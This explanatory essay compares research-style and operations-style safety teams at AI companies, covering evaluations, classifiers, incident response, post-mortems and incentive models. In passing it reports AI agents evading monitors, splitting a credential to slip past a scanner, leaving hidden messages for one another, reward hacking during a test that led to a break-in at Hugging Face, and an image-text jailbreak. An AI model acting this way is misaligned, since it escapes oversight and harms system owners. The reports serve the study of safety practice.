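# Research groups and operations teams: two ways of organizing AI safety work

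## What safety teams at AI companies do, and where their working habits come from

AI companies employ safety staff to prevent harm from people who misuse their models and from models that act in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, all have such staff. Some teams follow the research-group model and work much like university scientists. They pick a question, spend months on it and publish what they find. Others follow the operations-team model and work more like the security and reliability staff for a bank's website. They monitor a system that customers are using and step in when something goes wrong. Which approach a company relies on more affects the dangers it notices and how fast it acts on them.

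### The life of a model

Safety work changes as a model moves from training to public use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers most of the steps.

Safety work starts with a model's training. A large language model learns first from an enormous body of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards the better attempts. Safety staff try to influence both stages. For Astra, OpenAI changed the mix of text and the grading, and trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's Safeguards team works with the people who fine-tune its model, Claude. The team worked with ThroughLine, a firm that specializes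 in online crisis support, to study how Claude should answer people who write about self-harm, so that it would not simply refuse to talk to them.

Safety teams then run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities and behavior before it goes into use. Some check for dangerous abilities. Astra's hacking skill reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching protections to risks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Other tests check how the model behaves. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Red teams, which included OpenAI staff, outsiders and automated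 programs, also attacked Astra to find its weaknesses before real attackers could. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

Developers publish such results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it and what the tests showed. The card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the web forum LessWrong.

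AI companies often deploy a model internally before releasing it to the public, letting employees use it for tasks such as writing code. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it stays within what its developers and users want, before employees could use it. Monitoring also starts at this stage. In March 2026, OpenAI had one of its models review its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and send suspicious cases to human reviewers, which could catch problems only after they had happened (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Later, employees tried a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company cut off access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor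 that can pause a session while it is running, and then restored access for a limited number of employees.

Once a model is public, its safeguards have to deal with hostile users and work at enormous scale. The main tool is the classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares it to an email spam filter. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red-teaming Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy or medicine. Classifiers run during the conversation. When one flags something, Anthropic can steer the model's answer with extra instructions, stop the answer, warn the user or close the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that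 models read and write, without costing too much or bothering too many harmless users.

Safety teams use slower forms of monitoring to find patterns that aren't visible in any single message. For example, each request in a propaganda campaign may look innocent. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then examines the summaries for signs of a campaign or other large-scale misuse. OpenAI also monitors its Astra model itself for misbehavior whenever a customer has it use tools.

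Staff at AI companies take turns being on call to respond to incidents. The person on call may have to decide within minutes, with poor information, whether to shut something down. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity while the company was testing its models' hacking abilities. Responders traced the activity to AI agents that were leaving messages for one another, and the on-call staff decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

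After an incident, the company writes a review of what happened, why, and what it will change. Engineers often call this a post-mortem, the word Axios used in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which reported that OpenAI planned to publish one. The company did so on August 26, with a summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It admitted a problem that was more organizational than technical. A team inside the company had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because of the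 incident, OpenAI also halted some of Astra's training for two weeks to strengthen the surrounding security, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### Habits from machine-learning research

Much of the work before release follows the customs of machine-learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda by researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, is a good example of how safety took on those customs. It aimed to get away from speculation about superintelligent machines. It focused on accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer has a goal in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected, and it chose problems "ready for experimentation today".

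"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposed experiments for each. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid them (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It has to behave well even though people can check its work only occasionally (scalable oversight). It also has to try new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and to cope when it moves from an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

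Amodei and colleagues' approach to side effects is a good example of how researchers think. They conceded that each system's designer could handle side effects case by case, but they preferred to look for a general solution, because knocking over furniture is bad in nearly every job and a method that works for one robot might work for another. If a general method succeeds, one result protects many systems, but it may also miss problems specific to one system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined this risk by matching three of the five problems with real cases and looking for aspects that the original framework did not adequately address.

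The agenda has since proved better at predicting failures than at preventing them. OpenAI named reward hacking as a primary driver of the July 2026 break-in, in which the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Researchers had described that kind of failure ten years earlier, and companies had worked on it since.

A finding in this tradition becomes a paper. In peer review, other specialists judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims before a conference or journal accepts it. Since that takes time, most machine-learning researchers first post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before the review is finished. Safety researchers have gone further than most in bypassing peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which some people publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong, where comments arrive quickly. Marius Hobbhahn,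 who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the outlet that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Companies also review drafts internally. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts, mostly to check how they would look. The employee spoke anonymously and about one company, so it is hard to know how common this is.

Published papers give a rough picture of the research side. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% dealt with better ways of training models on human feedback, 24% with interpretability (the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model), and 11% with evaluations of dangerous abilities. The count leaves out unpublished work and, by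 design, the repair of systems already in use, so an operations team could do a lot of work that hardly appears in it.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people working on AI safety form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members work at companies, universities and policy organizations, so a researcher at an AI company may care as much about the opinions of peers elsewhere as about those of the company's product team. Transformer cites critics who see a danger of groupthink in such a close-knit community.

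The field also does not always do the checking that gives academic work its authority. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their own limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. A pilot with ten papers and one coder cannot settle much, but it suggests that independent checking is uncommon (the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks is about 28%). Navaie argues that this matters more in safety than in most of machine learning, because a safety researcher has to show that something will *not* happen, and a high average score is poor evidence for that.

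### Habits from running internet services

The other set of habits comes from companies that run websites and apps for millions of people. Their trust-and-safety staff write the rules for users and enforce them against spammers, fraudsters and more serious offenders. Security engineers deal with intruders. Reliability engineers keep the service running, and they made on-call rotas and post-mortems routine. An AI developer has little use for these habits until it releases its models.

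OpenAI began to need product safety work in 2020, when it let outside developers build products on its language model GPT-3. Steven Adler joined that December to run product safety, and he described the job in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The company had about 180 people, about 30 of them on the applied side. It had no content policy, only terms of service that ruled out obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance. Adler had to work out which uses OpenAI would accept, how to tell when customers broke the rules, and how to respond.

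OpenAI's content filter was, as Adler remembers it, "really, really inaccurate". Such a filter scores each piece of text, and the company chooses the score at which text counts as a violation. A lower threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text. Adler experimented with the settings and found that better ones would improve compliance and make the product easier to use. This kind of work is unlikely to win a conference prize, but customers would have noticed the difference at once. Later projects replaced the filter and led to OpenAI's moderation API, a service that checks text for developers.

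By 2025 Anthropic's Safeguards team resembled a safety team at an internet company. Its members came from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They compared uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, monitored hacker forums, and paid outsiders who found weaknesses in the defenses. But the research and operations traditions were never completely separate. Anthropic describes the enforcement systems as a challenge for machine-learning research as well as engineering, since someone has to invent a classifier before a team can operate it.

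### Why the choice matters more in 2026

It has become hard to defend the idea that researchers study a model until release and an operations team looks after it from then on, though one could imagine that simple division of labor with an older chatbot.

One reason is that models now work as agents, acting on a computer by themselves for what OpenAI describes as "hours, days, or even weeks". Many older safeguards judge one action at a time. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole credential. Individual steps in a case like this may not look alarming, so someone has to watch the entire sequence, which is operations work. Someone also has to work out how a monitor can recognize a bad sequence, which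 is still a research question.

Models can also cause harm before release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release publicly, and the break-in happened during an evaluation, the stage that most resembles a laboratory experiment. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. Its engineers later calculated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company's automated alerts now page researchers as well as security engineers, so people who used to work mainly on experiments may also have to respond to alarms.

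Safety teams at AI companies also have less time. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and the *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both on September 1. It announced version 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of these were upgrades rather than new models, but the gaps were only nine to twelve weeks. If a researcher had finished a paper on Claude Fable 5 the day the model came out and sent it to a conference with the three-month review Hobbhahn describes, the decision would have come back about a week after Anthropic released version 5.1.

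## The two models defined and tested on borderline cases

Asking five questions about how a safety team works is a clearer way to tell which model it follows than looking at job titles, because researchers now respond to alarms and operations staff sometimes publish papers.

| Question | Research-group model | Operations-team model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | The researchers, within a broad mission | Events in live systems and the company's release plans |
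| What is the unit of output? | A finding that holds beyond one product | A failure found, stopped or ruled out in a particular system |
| Whose timetable applies? | The researchers' own: they stop when the answer is convincing | The system's: before the launch, or while the attack is going on |
| Who must accept the output? | Other specialists, who decide whether to believe and use it | The people who run the system, who have to act on it |
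| What does a year without findings mean? | A hard question or bad luck, and perhaps a negative result worth publishing | A safe system or blind monitoring, and the team has to find out which |

Both columns are what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, descriptions deliberately simplified and exaggerated for comparison with real cases. Most real teams mix the two, either by design, as hybrid teams do, or because they drifted into it.

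The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has to draw a similar line between its own projects, because federal rules protect people who take part in research. The rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". CDC's *Distinguishing Public Health Research and Public Health Nonresearch* (2010) emphasizes the word "designed", classifying a project as research if its purpose is to produce knowledge that applies beyond the people it studies, and as nonresearch if its purpose is to control a health problem. Methods and results can't separate the two, because disease control also involves systematic data collection and sometimes produces equally general knowledge.

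NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, defines operations in a 2016 order, *Policy on Research and Development Transitions*, as "sustained, systematic, reliable, and robust mission activities" with a commitment to deliver specified products. One of its examples is a weather model that runs routinely. Forecasters have to issue each forecast on schedule, even when a more interesting problem comes up.

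Purpose is harder to use as a test at an AI company, because a research group and an operations team would both say they exist to prevent harm. The five questions are mostly about things an outsider could check, such as who can change the team's plans.

The source of the agenda affects what a team notices. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website. Academic work on fooling machine-learning systems had concentrated on sophisticated attacks, such as using a model's internal mathematics to calculate a damaging input. In 100 web pages that might have been made to fool a phishing detector, the researchers found simple tricks such as cropping a page or stretching a logo. Researchers who choose their own questions can miss such tricks for years, while a team that took its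 agenda from real attacks would probably have seen them in its first week.

A year without findings also means different things for a research group and an operations team. *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide to what counts as research and development, includes an uncertain outcome among its criteria. A research group that always found something would probably be choosing questions that were too easy. Hawkes (2019) told security researchers to "embrace and celebrate negative results" in *Project Zero*, a talk about the Google team of that name, which looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software. An operations team that finds nothing can't celebrate so quickly, because its monitoring may have missed everything.

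### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Companies also differ in where they put their safety staff, how independent those staff are of the developers, and how severe the harms they work on are. Each of these can change while the organizational model stays the same, though people often treat them as part of the same choice.

Researchers and operations staff can both work either in one central team or within a company's product groups. Silvanovich and Hawkes, both then at Project Zero, describe "security champion" programs, in which members of a development team work with the security team to make their own software safer. A champion and a central security team may look for the same mistakes before the same release, so both do operations work. A company could also place an interpretability researcher in each product group and let that person keep choosing the questions,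 though product work would probably start to take up some of their time.

Project Zero's independence varies with whose software it is studying. The team studies software from many companies, including Google, so its researchers are outsiders to Microsoft but colleagues of the developers of Google's Chrome browser. They do the same work in both cases. When the team finds a flaw in Chrome or Google's Android system, it follows the same process as an outside researcher, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Google's product teams also get no early look at flaws in other companies' software, even software that Google relies on.

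The severity of the harm can vary as well, as it does in the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which wrote the paper on 100 products. For one operation, testers gave an image generator prompts that mentioned "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labeled the people in them by hand. For another, they connected a language model to speech software and showed that it could run a telephone scam from end to end. They also posed as users in distress, including one who spoke of self-harm. The team brings in specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons. It describes all its attacks with the same scheme, whatever the harm: the system, the person the team imitates, the techniques, the weakness and the impact.

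Work on preventing catastrophic harm can include operations as well as research. People associate it with research because nobody can collect incident reports about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But once Anthropic had built its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, someone had to run it every day.

### One flaw, two responses

Suppose two companies, one with only an operations team and the other with only a research group, have each released a model that accepts images. Both learn that their model will help with a crime if a user writes the request across an image, although it usually refuses the same request as typed text. Microsoft's red team found this weakness in a real model.

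The operations team first wants to know whether anyone is using the trick, so on Monday its on-call engineer searches recent traffic for pictures with writing on them. The engineer bans the worst accounts and adds a crude barrier, perhaps a program that reads the writing and passes it to the existing classifier. The barrier also blocks some harmless photographs of street signs and homework. By the end of the week the team has adjusted the threshold, tried the obvious variants of the trick and written a post-mortem. By month three the team has closed the case and no longer thinks about the trick, though an automatic test checks each new version for it.

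The company has protected its users quickly but still doesn't know why safety training that worked on typed text failed on pictures. The weakness may come back with handwriting or speech, and the next model may well have it too, so the team will have to block it each time it appears.

The research group spends Monday reproducing the result and arguing about what it means. In week one it tries the trick on other models and designs an experiment to compare explanations. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the real case to insufficient safety training, and such a group would begin with roughly that idea. It would ask whether the training included too few pictures, or whether the model handles writing in images in some way that the training didn't cover. By month three the group has a preprint and, with luck, a change to training that protects later models against a family of attacks. But during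 those three months, anyone who had heard of the trick could use it, and plenty of people might have heard of it, since handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on web forums.

Real research groups usually behave better than this. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero told SecurityWeek that she reports a flaw to the software's vendor as soon as she finds it. In 2025, the team also began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announced the report without the technical details (Willis, 2025). It has generally published the details around three or four months after reporting the flaw.

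Reporting a flaw promptly helps only if someone acts on the report, though. For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. Delay has also become more dangerous. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that language models have helped attackers find and exploit flaws faster and have made it more likely that several people will discover the same flaw. Silvanovich is writing about ordinary software, but there is little reason to think jailbreaks stay secret longer.

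### Four borderline teams

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. It then published eight general lessons from those operations, which makes it look like a research group.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the team fits the operations model. Its workload comes from Microsoft's products. Testing them entirely by hand became impractical as their number grew, so the team built a tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work. Many of its results each concern a single system. For example, testers found an outdated component in a video-processing application that an attacker could exploit with a specially made video file, possibly reaching internal resources. The people who ran the service updated the component and cut it off from the network.

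The red team identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. A team can therefore follow the operations model without controlling the product, as long as its reports go to people who do.

Some of the red team's work is closer to research. When a model gains an ability that existing tests don't cover, such as unusual persuasiveness, the red team helps define the new kind of harm and builds ways to probe for it. Partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks. The red team is mainly an operations team that also does some research, and I would be surprised if a large red team did none.

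Publishing the lessons doesn't change this. The same question arises in medicine when hospitals improve their own care and want to write about it. HHS, the US health department, advises that an intention to publish doesn't by itself make such a project research, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. NIH (2026), the government's medical research agency, tells its staff that they may publish quality-improvement work without turning it into research. By the same reasoning, an AI company's unpublished experiments can still be research.

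Project Zero raises the opposite problem, because its public deadlines and thousands of bug reports make it look like an operations unit. When Google founded it, Evans (2014) promised to send reports to vendors as close to real time as possible, but also said that the team would work on "anything else that our researchers decide is a worthwhile investment". One researcher, Gal Beniamini, spent about six and a half months on Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips. That work produced 16 vulnerability reports, a five-part series of blog posts and a way to take over a phone through Wi-Fi without its owner touching anything.

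The deadlines apply to the vendors. Under the policy that Silvanovich announced on November 13, 2026, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The policy does not limit how long a researcher may spend looking for a flaw.

Vendors still matter, because users are safe only once someone has written and installed a fix. Of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero counted in July 2025, it had published 95 when no patch was available. But a vendor can't normally veto publication. In an early dispute, the team held to its 90-day deadline on a Windows 8.1 flaw even though Microsoft had responded to the report, according to Communications of the ACM. Hawkes described the team's role in wider design changes as "advocates more than decision makers", a description that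 wouldn't usually fit an on-call engineer.

For now, Project Zero remains a research group with an unusually strict hand-over, but AI is moving it somewhat closer to being an operations team. Its researchers now find several flaws a week in software that used to yield a few a year, and Silvanovich wanted a policy that both its researchers and the vendors could automate.

Threat-intelligence teams, which investigate attackers, also publish regularly. The team described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* issues reports, bans accounts and helps improve safeguards. Disease surveillance in the US is comparable. States send CDC data on certain diseases, and CDC publishes the figures every week, but it classes the system as nonresearch because the purpose is to control disease. Later analysis of the combined data to learn something new can be research.

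A report on one propaganda campaign resembles the weekly figures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is more like the later analysis. The group studied statistics on software flaws and found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit them. An operations team can do a research project like this without becoming a research group, as long as what attackers do still determines most of its work.

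Evaluators whose tests decide whether a model is released are the hardest case to classify. CDC counts the evaluation of a new or untested treatment as research and the routine assessment of an established program as nonresearch. That rule is little help here because every new AI model is untested in some sense. NOAA's approach fits better. Researchers and forecasters develop new methods together in its "testbeds", while its "proving grounds" are for checking whether methods that have already passed developmental testing are ready for daily use.

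Inventing a test of whether a model can evade its monitors is research. It may take months, and the test may turn out to measure something else. Running the finished test on each new model is operations work, and a manager needs the result by the launch date. The same evaluator may do both in one week. The difference is clearest when a result is inconclusive. A researcher can report that and plan another experiment, but the manager still has to decide whether to release the model.

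Agenda and timetable sort these teams much better than unit of output does, since Project Zero and Microsoft's red team both produce reports of flaws. Who must accept the work usually sorts them the same way. A practical test is to ask what a team would do next month if no product were due for release and no alarm went off. Project Zero's researchers would carry on with whatever they had chosen. Microsoft's red team would soon run short of products to test, and the evaluators would probably go back to inventing tests.

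## What each model rewards

What a safety team does in a quiet month depends partly on what its members gain from their work. Under either model, most of them want to prevent harm, but they also want promotions, interesting problems and the respect of people they admire. Research groups and operations teams reward different behavior with these things.

In a research group, much of the reward for a finding comes from outside the company. A paper carries its authors' names, other researchers cite it, and the authors keep the credit if they change employers. Most of that credit goes to whoever reports a finding first. The second team to show that a model can evade its monitors will attract much less attention, even if its evidence is better. That may be one reason Navaie found so little independent checking.

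*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, gives some idea of what researchers value. OpenAI had just fired three safety employees, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni introduced themselves to the company's oversight bodies by listing their work. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made popular. Balesni had been one of the first people to notice that AI models were starting to recognize when someone was evaluating them. All three had helped start a position paper with people from across the industry. Korbak and Balesni also listed some operations work, their part in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

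An operations team gains little from a new fix when a familiar one works. The familiar fix is often better, because the on-call staff already know how it fails. Team members earn respect by keeping the system reliable and responding quickly to problems. Hardly anyone outside the company sees this work. Few of OpenAI's early customers, for example, would have known that Steven Adler was adjusting the content filter.

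It is also hard to credit someone for preventing an incident, because there is often nothing to show for it. Halting a valuable training run over a false alarm annoys many colleagues, and after doing that twice, most people would hesitate longer before halting another. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts probably reduces this pressure, because a person who follows it takes less of the blame for the interruption.

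Freedom to choose projects is also a reward. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) compare universities, which offer this freedom and can hire scientists more cheaply, with firms, which can tell them what to work on. Scientists who choose freely may pick projects that interest them or raise their prestige but have little immediate economic value. Which arrangement works better depends on how far the research is from a product. Something similar is probably true inside an AI company, where a researcher studying how deception arises in language models needs freedom more than one whose classifier has to be ready for next month's launch.

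### A model of divided effort

Many safety employees do both kinds of work, so rewarding one kind can affect how much they do of the other. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should reward someone with several tasks when only some are easy to measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests covered.

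A simplified version of their model fits a safety employee who spends effort t1 on publishable work and t2 on catching failures. Each unit of effort brings a reward of b1 or b2, which may include promotion and reputation as well as money. Effort also has a cost for the employee:

½(t1² + t2²) + g·t1·t2

Because of the squares, each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number g measures how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. If g is 0, it has no effect. If g is close to 1, an hour on one task tires the employee for the other almost as much as an hour on that other task would.

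The employee chooses the amounts of effort that make the rewards minus the cost as large as possible:

b1·t1 + b2·t2 − ½(t1² + t2²) − g·t1·t2

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task would bring in exactly as much as it costs. For the two tasks, that means:

b1 = t1 + g·t2

b2 = t2 + g·t1

Putting t1 = b1 − g·t2 into the second equation gives t2, and the same step the other way round gives t1:

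t1 = (b1 − g·b2)/(1 − g²)

t2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

b1 has a minus sign in the formula for t2, so a bigger reward for papers reduces the effort on catching failures, even if the company doesn't change the reward for catching failures. The table gives three cases with g = 0.5.

| Reward for publishable work (b1) | Reward for catching failures (b2) | Effort on publishable work (t1) | Effort on catching failures (t2) |
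|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

Raising b1 from 0.8 to 1.0 halves the effort on catching failures. At 1.2 the employee stops looking for failures. Beyond that point the formulas no longer apply, because effort can't be negative. The company can undo the damage by raising b2 to 0.7, as in the last row.

That remedy works only if the company can tell who is catching failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom were most interested in cases where the employer can't. The employee may still do some of the unmeasured work out of pride or conscience, but the company can protect that work only by holding down the reward for the work it can measure. Suppose the company can measure publishable work perfectly and can't measure failure-catching at all. If a unit of publishable work is worth v1 to the company and a unit of failure-catching is worth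 v2, their formula for the best reward is v1 − g·v2. With g at 0.5 and both kinds of work equally valuable, the company should pay half of what publishable work is worth to it. If catching failures is more than twice as valuable, the best reward is negative, and the company would want to discourage papers.

In a more extreme case, Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a building contractor whose care and courtesy a homeowner needs but can't measure. The contractor can shift effort freely between these and finishing on time. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the homeowner can measure speed exactly.

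They also argued that an employer with two workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and offer the first stronger incentives. This would support separating research from operations if one team's work were clearly easier to measure, but it's unclear which team's is. A research team's papers are easy to count, but it may take years to learn whether a finding was right or useful. An operations team's response times are just as easy to measure, but estimating how much harm it prevented is mostly guesswork. In both teams, the easily measured work could still crowd out the rest.

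The simplified equations leave out luck. In the full model, the employer measures performance with some error, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it, so noisier measures call for weaker incentives. Both versions assume that the worker chooses once how to divide effort and is paid in proportion to measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A scientific reputation takes longer to build, and much of it depends on people outside the company, so an AI company has less control over b1 than the equations imply.

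The conclusion reverses when the two kinds of work help each other, which makes g negative. With g at −0.5, the same increase in b1 raises the effort on catching failures from 1.33 to 1.47. The two can help each other in safety work. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during internal use, the failures gave staff material for new tests. A researcher who understands why a model misbehaves should also be quicker to recognize the next case. But these benefits usually take weeks or months to appear, and one person can't write a paper and read through alerts at the same time, so the value of g probably depends on how far ahead the company is looking.

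### How drug companies rewarded both

Drug companies have faced a similar problem for decades. If a company rewards its scientists only for their reputations, they have reason to write papers and go to conferences instead of developing drugs. If it rewards them only for new drugs, they may lose touch with the science that later drugs will depend on. *Balancing Incentives* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999) tested whether companies that rewarded basic research more strongly also rewarded applied research more strongly. The multi-task model gives a reason to expect this, since b2 has to rise with b1 to keep effort on the second task from falling.

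The data came from the confidential records of ten companies that together funded about a quarter of the world's private pharmaceutical research. The records covered individual research programs, such as those on treatments for high blood pressure, from 1975 to 1990. They yielded more than 2,500 observations, each for one program in one year.

Cockburn and colleagues measured the reward for basic research by interviewing managers and scientists and scoring how far each company encouraged publication and based promotions on a scientist's standing in the outside scientific community. The reward for applied research was harder to observe. A typical team had four to seven scientists with doctorates, and the company generally couldn't tell who had contributed what, but it could reward the whole team with a bigger budget. So Cockburn and colleagues estimated how many important patents each program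 would normally produce and looked at what happened to its budget after an unexpectedly good year. They counted a patent as important if the company had filed for it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan.

Companies that promoted scientists for their outside reputations also increased research budgets more sharply after a surprise in patents. For an average research group with a reasonably large surprise, the difference would pay for about one more junior researcher. The budget rewards were weaker in companies that set research budgets more centrally.

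These results suggest that a company doesn't have to hold down the rewards for publication to protect applied work, as long as it can reward applied work too. They don't show that the two kinds of effort help each other, because companies have a reason to balance the rewards even when the efforts compete. They also don't show that companies that balanced the rewards discovered better drugs. Henderson and Cockburn had earlier found that research was more productive at companies that promoted scientists for their public standing, but this too was a correlation. Since promotion policies rarely changed during the period, much of the comparison is between ten companies that may have differed in other ways.

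The bigger difficulty in applying this to AI safety is that a prevented failure, unlike a patent, has no date or owner. The nearest equivalent might be a hand-over, when a research group's method enters a live monitor and catches things that the old monitor missed. An AI company could give the group more staff or computing time when this happens. That would reward researchers for useful work without asking them to give up papers, but it would do less for the engineers who keep the monitor running afterward.

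### What developers publish

Published papers give some evidence of what these rewards have led to. Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers up to mid-2024 and considered three incentives companies might have to do each kind of research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product.

Training on human feedback, the largest category in their count, does well by these standards. In its best-known form, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend users and damage the company's reputation. A company that wants a better product has good reason to pay for this research whether or not it cares much about safety.

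Delaney and colleagues expected the incentives for three other kinds of work to grow little. They found two papers on systems that are safe by design, for example through a formal proof that rules out certain behavior. They found one paper on deliberately creating small examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned models to study, and none specifically on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. That last gap looks worse after July 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face left messages for one another. They also found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, which is roughly what OpenAI's monitors for coding agents now do.

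The count is a historical record, and these examples show how quickly a subject can become urgent. To make it, the researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, included preprints whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation, and put each paper in the single category that fitted best. The incentive analysis was their own judgment and deliberately left out the values of employees and executives, which might lead a company to do more safety research than its commercial interests would suggest.

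Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of work in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, including research on systems already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with help from an OpenAI model, identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 from six American universities. For most comparisons they divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

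Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, and OpenAI's averaged 278. Citations partly reflect a company's fame and its access to the best models, but these figures still suggest that b1 is large for an employee who wants a reputation.

The companies' safety papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Strauss and colleagues looked for work on the consequences of use by searching titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas of concern, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. After the adjustment for authorship, the companies had about nine papers on medical settings, eight on misinformation and six on behavioral problems such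 as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them). Only four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering.

AI companies moderate and filter text every day, so the last number probably means that operations teams have little reason to write papers about what they learn. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, where some of that knowledge appears, and a keyword search will miss papers that use different words.

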